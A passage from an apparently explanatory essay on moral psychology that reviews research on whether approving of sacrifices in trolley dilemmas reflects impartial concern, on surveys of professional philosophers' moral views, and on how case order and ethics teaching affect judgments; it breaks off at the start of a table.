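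The researchers tested whether utilitarian answers go with concern for everyone in four studies with a total of 899 American online workers. Participants judged stories like Footbridge and filled in a questionnaire on psychopathic traits. One item, for example, says that the fittest succeed and that the losers are not one's concern. Each study then added other measures:

- Study 1 asked how acceptable people found six kinds of business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expense account by about $3,000 a year.
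- Study 2 asked how much of an imaginary $100 bonus people would give to a charity for poor countries, and how strongly they identified with all of humanity.
- Study 3 asked about duties that utilitarians such as Peter Singer defend, including helping people in great need abroad before people in less need at home.
- Study 4 used seven stories that stated outright which choice would do more good, because someone might reject Singer's duties only from a belief that foreign aid doesn't work. In one story, a man can save either his mother or an important peace negotiator.

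The table shows how each measure correlated with approval of the sacrifices. The last column controls for psychopathy by estimating the correlation among people with the same psychopathy score.

| | People | Measure | Correlation with approval | Controlling for psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 194 | Leniency about business misconduct | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Study 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −0.10 | −0.05 |
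| Study 2 | 283 | Imaginary donation | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Study 3 | 190 | Duties to distant people | about 0 | about 0 |
| Study 4 | 232 | Choosing the greater good | 0.04 | 0.07 |

If people approve of sacrifices because they care about everyone, the correlations in the last four rows should be clearly positive, but none is. The measures of impartial concern seem to work, because in Study 3 people who accepted the duties also said they would donate more (a correlation of 0.49). A weak positive link is still possible, since the 95% interval for Study 4 runs from about −0.09 to 0.17.

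Kahane and colleagues also claim, on weaker evidence, that utilitarian answers are strongly associated with attitudes directly opposed to utilitarianism. Leniency about misconduct may show tolerance rather than contempt for morality, and Gouiran and Cova found that people who reason well are also more lenient about minor wrongs. The Study 1 figures in the table use ratings of how wrong the sacrifice was. When Kahane and colleagues used yes-or-no answers instead, the link with leniency was no longer significant after they controlled for psychopathy. In Study 3, psychopathy had no significant link with approval.

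In Study 2, half of the dilemmas involved a sacrifice that would also save the participant, such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding you and other civilians. People who approved of more of these sacrifices donated less (a correlation of −0.18). In dilemmas where the sacrifice would benefit only other people, as in Footbridge, the correlation was −0.04. Approval also correlated with the belief that only self-interested actions are rational, at 0.19 when the sacrifice would save the participant and 0.09 when it would not. Selfish attitudes were therefore linked mainly to approval of sacrifices that served the participant's own interests. Participants overall also approved of these sacrifices more often, about 50% of the time against 40% for the others. Those with more psychopathic traits were especially likely to predict that they would actually carry out a sacrifice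 that saved themselves, but their moral judgments showed no significant extra preference for such sacrifices.

Other studies suggest that people who approve of sacrifices are often not impartial. Their approval depends on whether the people in the story are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, and black or white. In a 2012 study by Kahane's group, people who approved of more sacrifices were also no more willing than others to approve of lying for the greater good. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, who approve of more sacrifices than healthy people, are also more likely to refuse unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Refusing leaves both players worse off, so it is hard to see as an attempt to maximize welfare.

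### Two ways to reach the same answer

Greene and several co-authors replied to this critique in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018). They say they had always called an answer utilitarian simply because it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives. They distinguish five levels at which a judgment can be utilitarian. At the lowest, the judgment merely agrees with utilitarianism. At the four higher levels, the person calculates total well-being, cares about the greater good in the case at hand, cares about it in general, or consciously applies utilitarian theory.

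They also ran seven studies. When they counted approvals, they replicated many of the links Kahane and colleagues had found. They then used process dissociation, which estimates concern for outcomes (U) and aversion to causing harm (D) separately. Antisocial people scored lower on aversion to causing harm but not higher on concern for outcomes.

Suppose, for example, that everyone has a U of 0.3, but that D is 0.8 for people low in psychopathy and 0.5 for people high in it. When a harm does enough good to outweigh it, people low in psychopathy reject it 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, so they approve it 44% of the time. People high in psychopathy reject it 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time and approve it 65% of the time. On an ordinary set of dilemmas, they look much more utilitarian, though they care no more about outcomes than anyone else. They also approve of 35% of the harms that do too little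 good, compared with 14% for people low in psychopathy, which reveals their greater tolerance of harm.

This answers the charge that utilitarian answers come only from callousness. Two people can give the same answer when one cares a great deal about the five and the other cares little about the man on the bridge. Conway and colleagues also present evidence that ordinary people's utilitarian answers partly reflect a moral concern to minimize harm. In process dissociation studies, for example, people who see being moral as central to who they are tend to score higher on both U and D. The two tendencies cancel out when researchers only count approvals, so researchers using an ordinary set of dilemmas would miss the link with U.

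Two of the seven studies surveyed philosophers. Those who described themselves as utilitarians or consequentialists were more likely to approve of sacrifices than deontologists or virtue ethicists, who base ethics on good character. So answers to the dilemmas reflect a real disagreement between people who hold explicit moral theories. But ordinary people who approve of sacrifices don't necessarily share these philosophers' theory, as an essay in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out. Suppose 2 people in 100 are utilitarians, and both approve of the push, as do 30 of the other 98. Then only 2 of the 32 people who approve, or about 6%, are utilitarians.

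### What the two sides still dispute

Everett and Kahane (2020), in *Switching Tracks?*, accept that process dissociation can separate people who are indifferent to harm from people who want to save more lives, but they note that, on the evidence so far, indifference to harm contributes more to approval than concern for outcomes does. Neither side now holds that a person who approves of the push must be a utilitarian in any deeper sense, or that such approval always comes from callousness.

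The two sides also largely agree that the concern for outcomes is narrow. In Conway and colleagues' own data, people with a higher U were no more likely, and in some cases less likely, to say that rich people should do more for poor countries or that we must tackle climate change for the sake of future generations. They say that U reflects a commitment to "the local minimization of harm" rather than a wider pursuit of the greater good. This result is stronger evidence against a general utilitarian outlook than the 2015 studies were. Those studies controlled for psychopathy, but someone can have little aversion to harm without being psychopathic. U should exclude weak aversion to harm whatever its source, yet it shows no positive link with impartial concern.

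The remaining dispute is partly about words. Conway and colleagues still call any answer that favours the greater good "utilitarian". Everett and Kahane prefer "pro-sacrificial", which implies nothing about motives. They argue that if a judgment counts as utilitarian simply because it agrees with utilitarian theory, then the judgment that people should give up luxuries to help distant strangers counts just as much.

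Researchers also disagree about what a high U means. Everett and Kahane object that it is better to save more lives on nearly every moral theory, whereas utilitarianism requires saving the most lives possible, even if that means sacrificing 50 people to save 52. They know of no evidence that ordinary people with a high U believe this. But people can weigh outcomes as a utilitarian would in one kind of case without accepting the whole theory, and Conway and colleagues need to claim no more than this. On either view, a rise in utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas would not show that people had become more impartial.

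### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Finding out whether people are impartial requires asking about it directly. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale for this purpose. The scale uses specific claims because people who accept utilitarian principles in the abstract often accept the opposing rules as well. Participants rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Four statements measure acceptance of instrumental harm. One is that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several other innocent people. The other five measure impartial beneficence. One is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could donate it to causes that would help others a great deal.

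Ordinary morality falls far short of this ideal. Kahane and colleagues report that the median amount given to charity in Britain was £168 a year, when the median salary was about £27,000. Many effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find the best ways to help others, pledge at least 10% of their income. For someone on the median salary, 10% would be about £2,700 a year, or 16 times the median donation, and strict utilitarianism would arguably require even more.

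In the general public, the two subscales were independent, so how readily people accept harm for a greater good is a poor guide to how impartial they are. People who had more empathic concern, identified with all of humanity, or cared more about future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm, and Everett (2023) reports in *Impartial Beneficence* that they scored lower on impartial beneficence. Everett also reports a study in which people who had given a kidney to a stranger scored higher than others on impartial beneficence but not on instrumental harm.

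One possible explanation is temperament. A tough-minded person may easily dismiss both a rule against harming people and the idea that they owe money to strangers. A very empathetic person may find both compelling. If so, making people less emotional could make them more utilitarian about harm but less utilitarian about giving to strangers.

Participants' wish to make a good impression may exaggerate these opposite links. In an experiment with 23,000 people in 22 countries, participants placed less trust in political leaders who endorsed instrumental harm in dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic, and more trust in leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence. A participant who wants to look good would therefore agree with the statements about impartiality and reject the ones about harm. But this wish can't easily explain the results for the kidney donors, who gave up a kidney as well as answering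 a questionnaire.

Impartial answers, like approval of the push, can have more than one source. In Study 4 of the 2015 paper, people with more psychopathic traits were less inclined to say that one must make sacrifices for strangers, but more inclined to put the greater good before family and country (a correlation of 0.19). They may have had weaker attachments to family and country. Everett and Kahane suggest that a version of process dissociation could separate such people from those who care about everyone.

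Among moral philosophers, the two subscales were closely associated, as one would expect in a group that includes both utilitarians, whose theory implies both, and opponents who reject both. The theory connects the two because someone who thinks that only total well-being matters has no reason to spare one person when harming them would do more good. But one can accept impartiality without accepting the harm. A Kantian, for example, may hold that nobody may use the man on the bridge as a means because everyone deserves equal respect. The association therefore doesn't show whether studying philosophy leads people to connect the two ideas, or whether people who already accept both are more likely to become utilitarian philosophers.

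### Does deliberation affect both parts?

Although the two subscales are independent, thinking harder could still make everyone somewhat more willing to accept harm and somewhat more impartial. Similarly, exercise might improve both strength and mood even if strong people are no happier than weak ones. Greene's early statements of the dual-process model suggest that deliberation should have both effects, because they attribute utilitarian thinking in general to it. Favouring one's own family also seems at least as intuitive as refusing to push a man off a bridge.

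*Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (Capraro, Everett and Earp, 2019) tested this in three studies with online workers. Half the participants read a short passage saying that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions, then had to rely on emotion when answering the Oxford scale. The other half read the same passage about reason and had to rely on reason. Study 2 used a longer passage, with intuition in place of emotion. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. A positive *d* means that people who relied on reason agreed more.

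| | People | Instrumental harm: intuition | Instrumental harm: reason | *d* | Impartial beneficence: intuition | Impartial beneficence: reason | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 263 | 3.54 | 4.27 | 0.49 | 4.14 | 4.02 | −0.08 |
| Study 2 | 246 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 0.32 | 4.23 | 4.36 | 0.10 |
| Study 3 | 461 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 0.30 | 4.29 | 4.28 | −0.01 |

In all three studies, people told to rely on reason accepted instrumental harm significantly more than people told to rely on emotion or intuition. None of the differences in impartial beneficence was significant. But we can conclude that the instruction affected the two subscales differently only if the two effects differ significantly from each other. They did in Studies 1 and 3, but in Study 2 the *p*-value for this difference was 0.076, which missed the threshold the researchers had registered in advance.

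Weighted by sample size, the three effects on instrumental harm average about 0.36, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.23 to 0.48. The effects on impartial beneficence average zero, with an interval from about −0.13 to 0.13. The instructions clearly had a larger effect on acceptance of harm than on impartial beneficence. But the interval for impartial beneficence includes 0.09, the estimate from the larger meta-analysis of deliberation and sacrificial dilemmas. Deliberation could have a similarly small effect on impartial beneficence, and these studies would probably have missed it.

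The effect on instrumental harm is about four times that estimate, perhaps because telling people to use reason works better than giving them a deadline or a distracting task. But the instructions named reason and emotion, so participants could also have guessed what a "rational" answer was supposed to look like. Many people associate cold logic with the idea that the end justifies the means, while there may be no such stereotype about whether a rational person gives to charity. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that instructions of this kind have had much the same effects as time pressure and memory load in other areas, and in sacrificial dilemmas too. This only partly answers the concern, because the pooled effect of such treatments on dilemma answers is close to zero. They also suggest asking new participants to predict how someone who had read the instructions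 would answer. Correct predictions would make guessing a more plausible explanation.

Every participant read one of the two passages, so we can't tell from these studies whether reason made harm more acceptable or emotion made it less acceptable. The scale also can't separate greater concern for the people helped from weaker aversion to the harm. Simpson gave similar instructions to a student sample and used process dissociation to measure the two separately. Both changed, and the fall in aversion to harm was the larger change.

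Capraro and colleagues offer two speculative reasons why impartial beneficence might not respond. Rules against causing harm may come to mind more automatically than ideas about helping, so relying on intuition strengthens those rules more. Or partiality towards family and friends may be so ingrained, perhaps because it helped our ancestors to survive, that a few minutes of reasoning can't change it. Another possibility is that an instruction to rely on emotion strengthens both attachment to one's own family, which makes people more partial, and sympathy for a starving stranger, which makes them less so.

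In at least one case, sympathy seems to make people more impartial than deliberation does. Everett and Kahane describe an experiment in which people who relied on emotion gave humans less priority over animals than people who deliberated. If the result holds up, deliberation can make people less impartial. Gouiran and Cova's results on self-sacrifice also suggest this, since people who reasoned better were less likely to demand it.

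## What do professional philosophers believe?

In the experiments described so far, people thought about a moral problem for seconds or minutes. Professional philosophers spend years on such problems, read objections to their own views, and argue with colleagues who disagree. Only about three in ten accept consequentialism, and specialists in ethics are more likely than other philosophers to accept deontology. If reflection pulled people strongly towards consequentialism, we would expect most philosophers to accept it, especially those who specialize in ethics.

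### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

These figures come from a survey that Bourget and Chalmers ran in late 2020 with PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Of those invited, 6,112 were regular faculty members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US. The others worked elsewhere but had published in English. The survey had 100 questions. Everyone received the same 40 main questions, which include all those in the table below, and ten chosen at random from the other 60, and could then answer more.

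Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond than other philosophers. When Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for gender and specialty, support for consequentialism fell from 29.8% to 28.7%, and support for pushing the man in Footbridge fell from 21.4% to 20.2%. (These figures are slightly lower than those in the table because they also count people who skipped the question.) The known biases had little effect, but reweighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure. For example, people with firm views may have been more willing to respond.

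Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer. The inclusive figures count everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, while the exclusive figures leave out people who also chose another. Someone who accepts both consequentialism and virtue ethics is therefore counted in the inclusive figures for both views, but not in the exclusive figure for either. The percentages below are from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

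| Question | Answer | Inclusive | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theory (1,741 people) | Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% |
| | Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% |
| | Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% |
| Switch (1,736) | Turn the trolley | 63.42% | 62.50% |
| | Don't turn it | 13.31% | 12.62% |
| Footbridge (1,740) | Push | 21.95% | 21.55% |
| | Don't push | 56.03% | 55.80% |
| Experience machine (1,642) | Enter | 13.34% | 13.34% |
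| | Don't enter | 76.86% | 76.86% |

No moral theory has a majority on either count. About 30% of the people who accepted consequentialism also accepted another theory, but they need not think that each theory is partly true. Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, wrote in a comment on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Begins*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that utilitarianism supports elements of all three theories. For example, a utilitarian might encourage honest character and firm rules because they do the most good.

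Many philosophers declined to choose between the two options in the trolley cases. In Footbridge, 8.6% were undecided, 4.9% thought there was no fact of the matter, and 4.4% found the question too unclear to answer.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Refusing to enter suggests that you care about more than how your life feels. This counts against hedonism, the view that only pleasant experiences make a life go well, but not against consequentialism itself. In a separate question on well-being, only 12.7% of respondents accepted hedonism or a similar view. Few philosophers, then, can be utilitarians like Bentham, who measured results by pleasure and pain alone.

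### From theory to verdict

Philosophers who accept consequentialism are more likely to approve of the push, but they don't all simply apply their theory to the story as told. In the PhilPapers survey, 230 of the 482 people who accepted consequentialism (48%) would push, compared with 115 of the 845 who did not accept it (14%). The other consequentialists either said not to push or took no side. The correlation between accepting consequentialism and approving of the push was 0.42, one of the stronger links in the survey, and Conway and colleagues also found such a link among philosophers.

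Some of these consequentialists may judge acts by rules that have good results in general, and others accept deontology as well. Some may doubt that pushing someone off a bridge would stop a trolley, though the story stipulates that it would.

Among these philosophers, 36% accepted consequentialism, compared with 67% of those who would push. In this group, approving of the push is much better evidence that someone accepts the theory than it is in the general public, where utilitarians are rare.

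### Specialists in ethics

Philosophers of language may not have thought about moral theory since they were students. The 358 respondents who specialize in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, are a better test of what long reflection on morality does. Bourget and Chalmers compared them with everyone else, leaving out people who gave none of the listed answers, so the percentages are higher than in the previous table.

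| | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept deontology | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| Would turn the trolley in Switch | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Would push in Footbridge | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Would enter the experience machine | 12.9% | 16.4% |

The specialists in the last row come from value theory, a wider field that also includes political philosophy and aesthetics. All four differences are statistically significant. Bourget and Chalmers list no significant difference for consequentialism, which about 37% of all philosophers accepted by this count.

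Specialists were more willing than other philosophers to turn the trolley but less willing to push. Their approval of the two acts differed by 64 percentage points, compared with 53 for other philosophers. Specialists were more likely to draw the distinction that Foot and Thomson tried to explain than to conclude that if five lives are worth one in Switch, they are worth one in Footbridge too.

This does not show that studying ethics makes people deontologists, because deontologists may be more likely to specialize in ethics in the first place. A student who thinks that only results matter might find economics or charity work more useful than moral philosophy. Philosophy of religion has a similar pattern. There, 78% of specialists believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and a likely reason is that believers are more interested in the subject.

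### Changes since 2009

Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009, and they compared its 931 respondents from 99 leading departments with the 648 respondents from 100 similar departments in 2020. The share who chose consequentialism alone fell from 23.6% to 21.3%, and the share who chose deontology alone fell from 25.9% to 22.5%, while virtue ethics alone stayed at 18.2%. A larger share gave some other answer or combined several theories.

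They also compared the answers of people who took part both times, which is more useful here because changes in who enters the profession can't distort the result. Among these people, consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, deontology fell from 22.8% to 20.8%, and virtue ethics rose from 16.0% to 18.7%. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 337 people, so the number of consequentialists fell from about 99 to 80.

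The survey's new format may explain part of this fall. In 2020 it was easier to accept several theories, and a consequentialist who did so dropped out of the exclusive count. Bourget and Chalmers correct for this with a measure they call swing, which compares the change in one answer with the average change across all the answers to that question. The three theories lost an average of 1.7 points, so the swing against consequentialism was 5.7 − 1.7 = 4.0 points. This correction works only if the new format affected all three theories equally. The data are therefore weak evidence that philosophers are moving away from consequentialism, and no evidence that they are moving towards it.

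Among the people who answered twice, the largest change was in Switch, where the share who would turn the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4% and the share who would not rose from 6.2% to 10.7%. This may be because Footbridge was added in 2020, and people who have just refused to push often become more reluctant to turn the trolley. The change therefore may not mean that these philosophers had become less willing to sacrifice one person for five.

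This order effect may be large enough to explain most of the change. In the 2009 survey, about 10% of those who chose an option in Switch refused to turn the trolley. In 2020, 10.8% refused if they saw Switch before Footbridge, and 22.5% refused if they saw Footbridge first. So philosophers who had not yet seen Footbridge in 2020 answered Switch much as philosophers had in 2009. (One of Bourget and Chalmers's tables appears to have the two 2020 figures swapped, but their text and more detailed breakdown support the order given here.)

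### Philosophers and the public

Philosophers can seem more or less willing to push than other people, depending on which other people are asked and how. In Tinghög and colleagues' deadline experiment, about 20% of participants called the push morally right, averaged across the hurried and delayed groups. Among philosophers who chose an option, 28% favored pushing.

A much larger online study, described in Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?*, suggests the opposite. Participants had to choose between pushing the man and doing nothing, and about half chose to push.

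| | Question | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, all answers | What ought one to do? | 63% | 22% |
| Philosophers who chose an option | What ought one to do? | 83% | 28% |
| Tinghög and colleagues | Is the act morally right? | about 62% | about 20% |
| 70,000 online participants | Which do you choose? | about 80% | about 50% |

The wording could account for much of the difference. Someone who thinks that pushing is permissible but not required can call it morally right, or choose it in an online scenario, but won't say that one *ought* to push. The philosophers' question should therefore produce the lowest figure. The online participants also had only two options, while the philosophers could choose neither, and more than a fifth did.

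The groups differ in other ways too. The online participants were volunteers visiting a website about the ethics of self-driving cars, and its game-like format may make the harm feel less real. To find out whether philosophers answer differently, researchers would have to ask philosophers and other people of similar age and education the same question.

### What the lack of a majority shows

The survey is hard to reconcile with a strong and steady pull towards consequentialism. If 20% of philosophers were consequentialists at the start of their careers, 5% of the others became consequentialists each year, and nobody ever gave the theory up, 71% would be consequentialists after 20 years. At that rate, the share of consequentialists among people who answered both surveys would have risen from 29% to about 60% in 11 years, but it fell.

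A weaker effect is harder to rule out. Few people outside philosophy have a worked-out moral theory, and if only 5% of philosophers would have become consequentialists without studying the subject, then 31% is a large increase, but there is no good estimate of that starting figure. Reflection could also have most of its effect in the first few years of study, after which people mostly defend the views they have. Comparing the same professors in 2009 and 2020 would miss that early effect.

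Reflection could also be changing philosophers' minds even if the percentage of consequentialists stays stable. If 2% of non-consequentialists adopt consequentialism each year and 5% of consequentialists abandon it, the share of consequentialists settles at 2 / (2 + 5), or about 29%, while people keep switching in both directions. But someone who expects reflection to lead to consequentialism would then need to explain why so many reflective people abandon it.

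One possible explanation is that careers in philosophy reward disagreement. Papers that find a flaw in someone else's theory or defend a new one are easier to publish than papers that merely agree with the majority. These incentives could keep philosophers divided among three theories even if the arguments favoured one of them.

Philosophers agree on other questions despite these career incentives. In the same survey, 82% considered abortion permissible in the first three months, 75% considered capital punishment impermissible, and 80% believed that the external world exists and that we can know about it. Careerism may affect disputes between moral theories more than questions about particular practices, because a philosopher can spend a lifetime on a theory. But if incentives were the main cause of disagreement, it would be odd for philosophers to agree so widely on abortion, which they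 have also published a great deal about.

Philosophers also learn from one another, so the 1,785 respondents are not independent tests of reflection. Of these respondents, 80% worked in the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy departments in English-speaking countries, and the questions left out non-Western traditions. Philosophers working in the US were less likely to accept consequentialism (a correlation of −0.13), specialists in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy were more likely to accept virtue ethics (0.15), and specialists in political philosophy were more likely to accept deontology (0.16). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that philosophers' starting points still affect their views after years of reflection, or that philosophers choose places and subjects that suit their views.

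### Who becomes a consequentialist?

Selection could hide even a strong effect of reflection, because surveys of philosophers only include people who stayed in the field. Suppose that 30 of 100 students begin as consequentialists, and that studying ethics persuades another 20. Suppose also that consequentialists are more likely to leave for jobs where they can do more good, so that only 20 of the 50 stay in philosophy, compared with 40 of the 50 others. A survey of the remaining 60 would find 33% consequentialists, even though reflection had raised the share from 30% to 50%. Selection could also make reflection appear to have an effect when it has none. If consequentialists enjoyed philosophy more and stayed longer, they would become more common in the profession without anyone changing their mind.

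Nobody has measured how large these effects are, but researchers have looked for traits that might make some people more receptive to consequentialism. Yaden and Anderson (2021), in *The psychology of philosophy*, gave 314 professional philosophers the questions from the first PhilPapers survey and psychological questionnaires. Personality and demographic background predicted philosophical views poorly or not at all. But philosophers with a greater interest in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists and to believe that everything is physical.

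The link with numbers resembles the results for laypeople, among whom those who do well on arithmetic puzzles often give more utilitarian answers. An interest in numbers might make arguments about adding up benefits more appealing, or it might just be common among people with a scientific outlook. The PhilPapers data give some support to the second explanation. According to PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, approval of turning the trolley in 2009 correlated at about 0.20 with both atheism and scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories describe the world accurately. In either case, people probably bring their interest in numbers to philosophy rather than acquire it there.

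In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, Byrd (2022) tested more directly whether reflection is linked to philosophical views, in two studies with a total of 1,299 philosophers and laypeople. People who did better on reflection tests were more likely to favour sacrificing one person to save several. But most of the links between test scores and philosophical views were no longer detectable once Byrd controlled for factors including numeracy, personality, philosophical training, age and gender.

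Adjusting for philosophical training, like adjusting for religion among laypeople, may remove part of the effect of reflection. Both studies measured people only once, so neither can show whether reflection made anyone a consequentialist.

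## Do philosophical training and argument change moral views?

Experiments can test whether something changes moral views in a way that a survey of philosophers can't, because the researchers decide who gets which treatment. Some give trained philosophers the same cases in different orders, to see whether years of study have made their verdicts stable. Others give some students a moral argument and compare them with students who didn't get it.

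### Which case comes first

Someone with a settled view of the trolley cases should reach the same verdicts whichever case comes first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether order changed the verdicts of professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. Among the philosophers, 54% rated the acts in Switch and Footbridge as equally good or bad when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Footbridge came first. The figures for academics in other fields were 55% and 71%, so philosophical training did not visibly reduce the effect of order.

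Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second study to test whether these philosophers might have answered carelessly or never made up their minds about the cases. The study, published in 2015 as *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was a version of Footbridge for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and the victim falls in front of the runaway boxcar without anyone touching him.

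| | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The order effect is stronger in one direction. People who have just condemned the push judge the switch much more harshly, but people who have just approved of the switch judge the push only a little more leniently. If people in this experiment were trying to be consistent, doing so made their judgments less utilitarian on balance.

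Among those who saw Footbridge, 24% rated the two acts equally when Switch came first and 45% when Switch came second. The order therefore decided the verdict for at least 21 people in 100. The other 79 may have had stable views, but the researchers found no kind of expertise that identified them. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the main principle philosophers use to explain it, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion on these issues before the experiment. Neither group was less affected by order than other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the acts equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The figures for the remaining philosophers were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups' order effects could be due to chance.

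An order effect can be rational. A person who sees Switch first rates it before Footbridge has given her any reason for doubt, while a person who sees Footbridge first can apply what she learned from it to Switch. This defence is reasonable for newcomers to the cases but less convincing for people who had known both for years and presumably had little left to learn from them.

Wording also affected the philosophers. In another part of the 2015 study, participants read about a disaster, such as a disease, that would kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 but would otherwise save nobody. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble. When the same options were described by how many would die, 79% did. The figures for the other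 academics were 43% and 83%.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, and neither breaks a rule against harming anyone. The choice therefore has little to do with deontology, and people who were comparing only outcomes could still be swayed by how the programmes were described. Reading "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200 could justify favouring the safe option under that wording, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the experts presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

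In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five such effects. Across the five, the wording influenced both groups, and its effect on philosophers was slightly but not significantly smaller. The philosophers seemed to do better in one story, in which making a noise would divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more with making the noise when the question mentioned the five who would be saved instead of the man who would be killed, while philosophers showed no significant difference. One of the researchers acknowledged that this result would not be significant after correcting for the number of effects tested, though he expected it to replicate.

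### From cases to principles

Philosophers could use their principles to correct unstable verdicts if the principles were stable. The principle most often used to separate Switch from Footbridge is the doctrine of the double effect, the view that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. At the end of the 2012 study, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine. Schwitzgebel's post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Footbridge first.

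The gap grew when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether a drunk driver who kills someone is worse than one who by luck hits only a tree. 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine when both pairs were in the order that encourages people to see a difference, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among those with a doctorate and competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

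All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered this question, so the learning defence no longer works. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that some philosophers let the order of the cases influence their verdicts and then chose a principle to fit. If so, a seemingly considered decision to accept or reject a rule depends partly on which example a person happened to see first. A philosopher whose teacher began with Footbridge might come to think that flipping the switch is wrong too, while a colleague who began with Switch might look for a principle that separates the two cases.

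But the effect on principles did not replicate in 2015, when 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, so it excludes an effect as large as the original 16 points. The second study differed from the first in that the disaster questions came between the trolley cases and the question about principles, and half of the participants were instructed to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not already know about this research answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether these differences mattered.

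One result from 2015 suggests that cases can shape principles. Philosophers said whether harming someone face to face is better than, worse than or the same as harming them from a distance. Of those who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming in person was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. There is good evidence that the order of cases affects verdicts, but the evidence that it also affects philosophers' principles is mixed.

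### An instruction to reflect

Half of the participants in the 2015 study had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. They were also asked to consider arguments for and against their first view and how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49. The order and wording effects were as large in this group as in the other.

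Reflection did change the verdicts. People told to reflect judged the push about 0.17 standard deviations more harshly than the control group did, and the trapdoor about 0.42 standard deviations more harshly. Their ratings of the switch did not differ significantly. They were also less likely to give the same rating to the two acts they saw (39% compared with 54%). Philosophers and other academics responded to the instruction in much the same way.

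This result, from a large sample of highly educated people assigned at random, is the opposite of what the dual-process model predicts. People who had to wait in Tinghög and colleagues' experiment also approved of the push less often. But the instruction required more than taking extra time. Someone who thinks about other versions of Footbridge may come up with something like Transplant and so become warier of the push. The finding may therefore be evidence about searching for arguments and comparisons more than about deliberation in general.

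In the same study, philosophers judged both the push and the switch slightly less harshly than other academics who answered the same questions. The difference was about 0.15 standard deviations in each case, though selection could explain it.

### Teaching students about meat

For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer planned to teach students an argument against eating meat and then look at what the students bought for lunch. All three expected the students' opinions to change. Cokelet and Singer also expected the students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference in what they bought.

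The 1,332 students came from four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that people's enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it in small groups for 50 minutes and could watch a video that included footage from factory farms. The others read and discussed an article by Singer about giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

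The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from the 495 students who used their student cards to buy food on campus. For both Riverside studies, the table leaves out purchases under $4.99 because these were mostly snacks and drinks. The second Riverside study and the one by Jalil and colleagues are described below.

| | Students taught about meat: before | Students taught about meat: after | Comparison students |
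|---|---|---|---|
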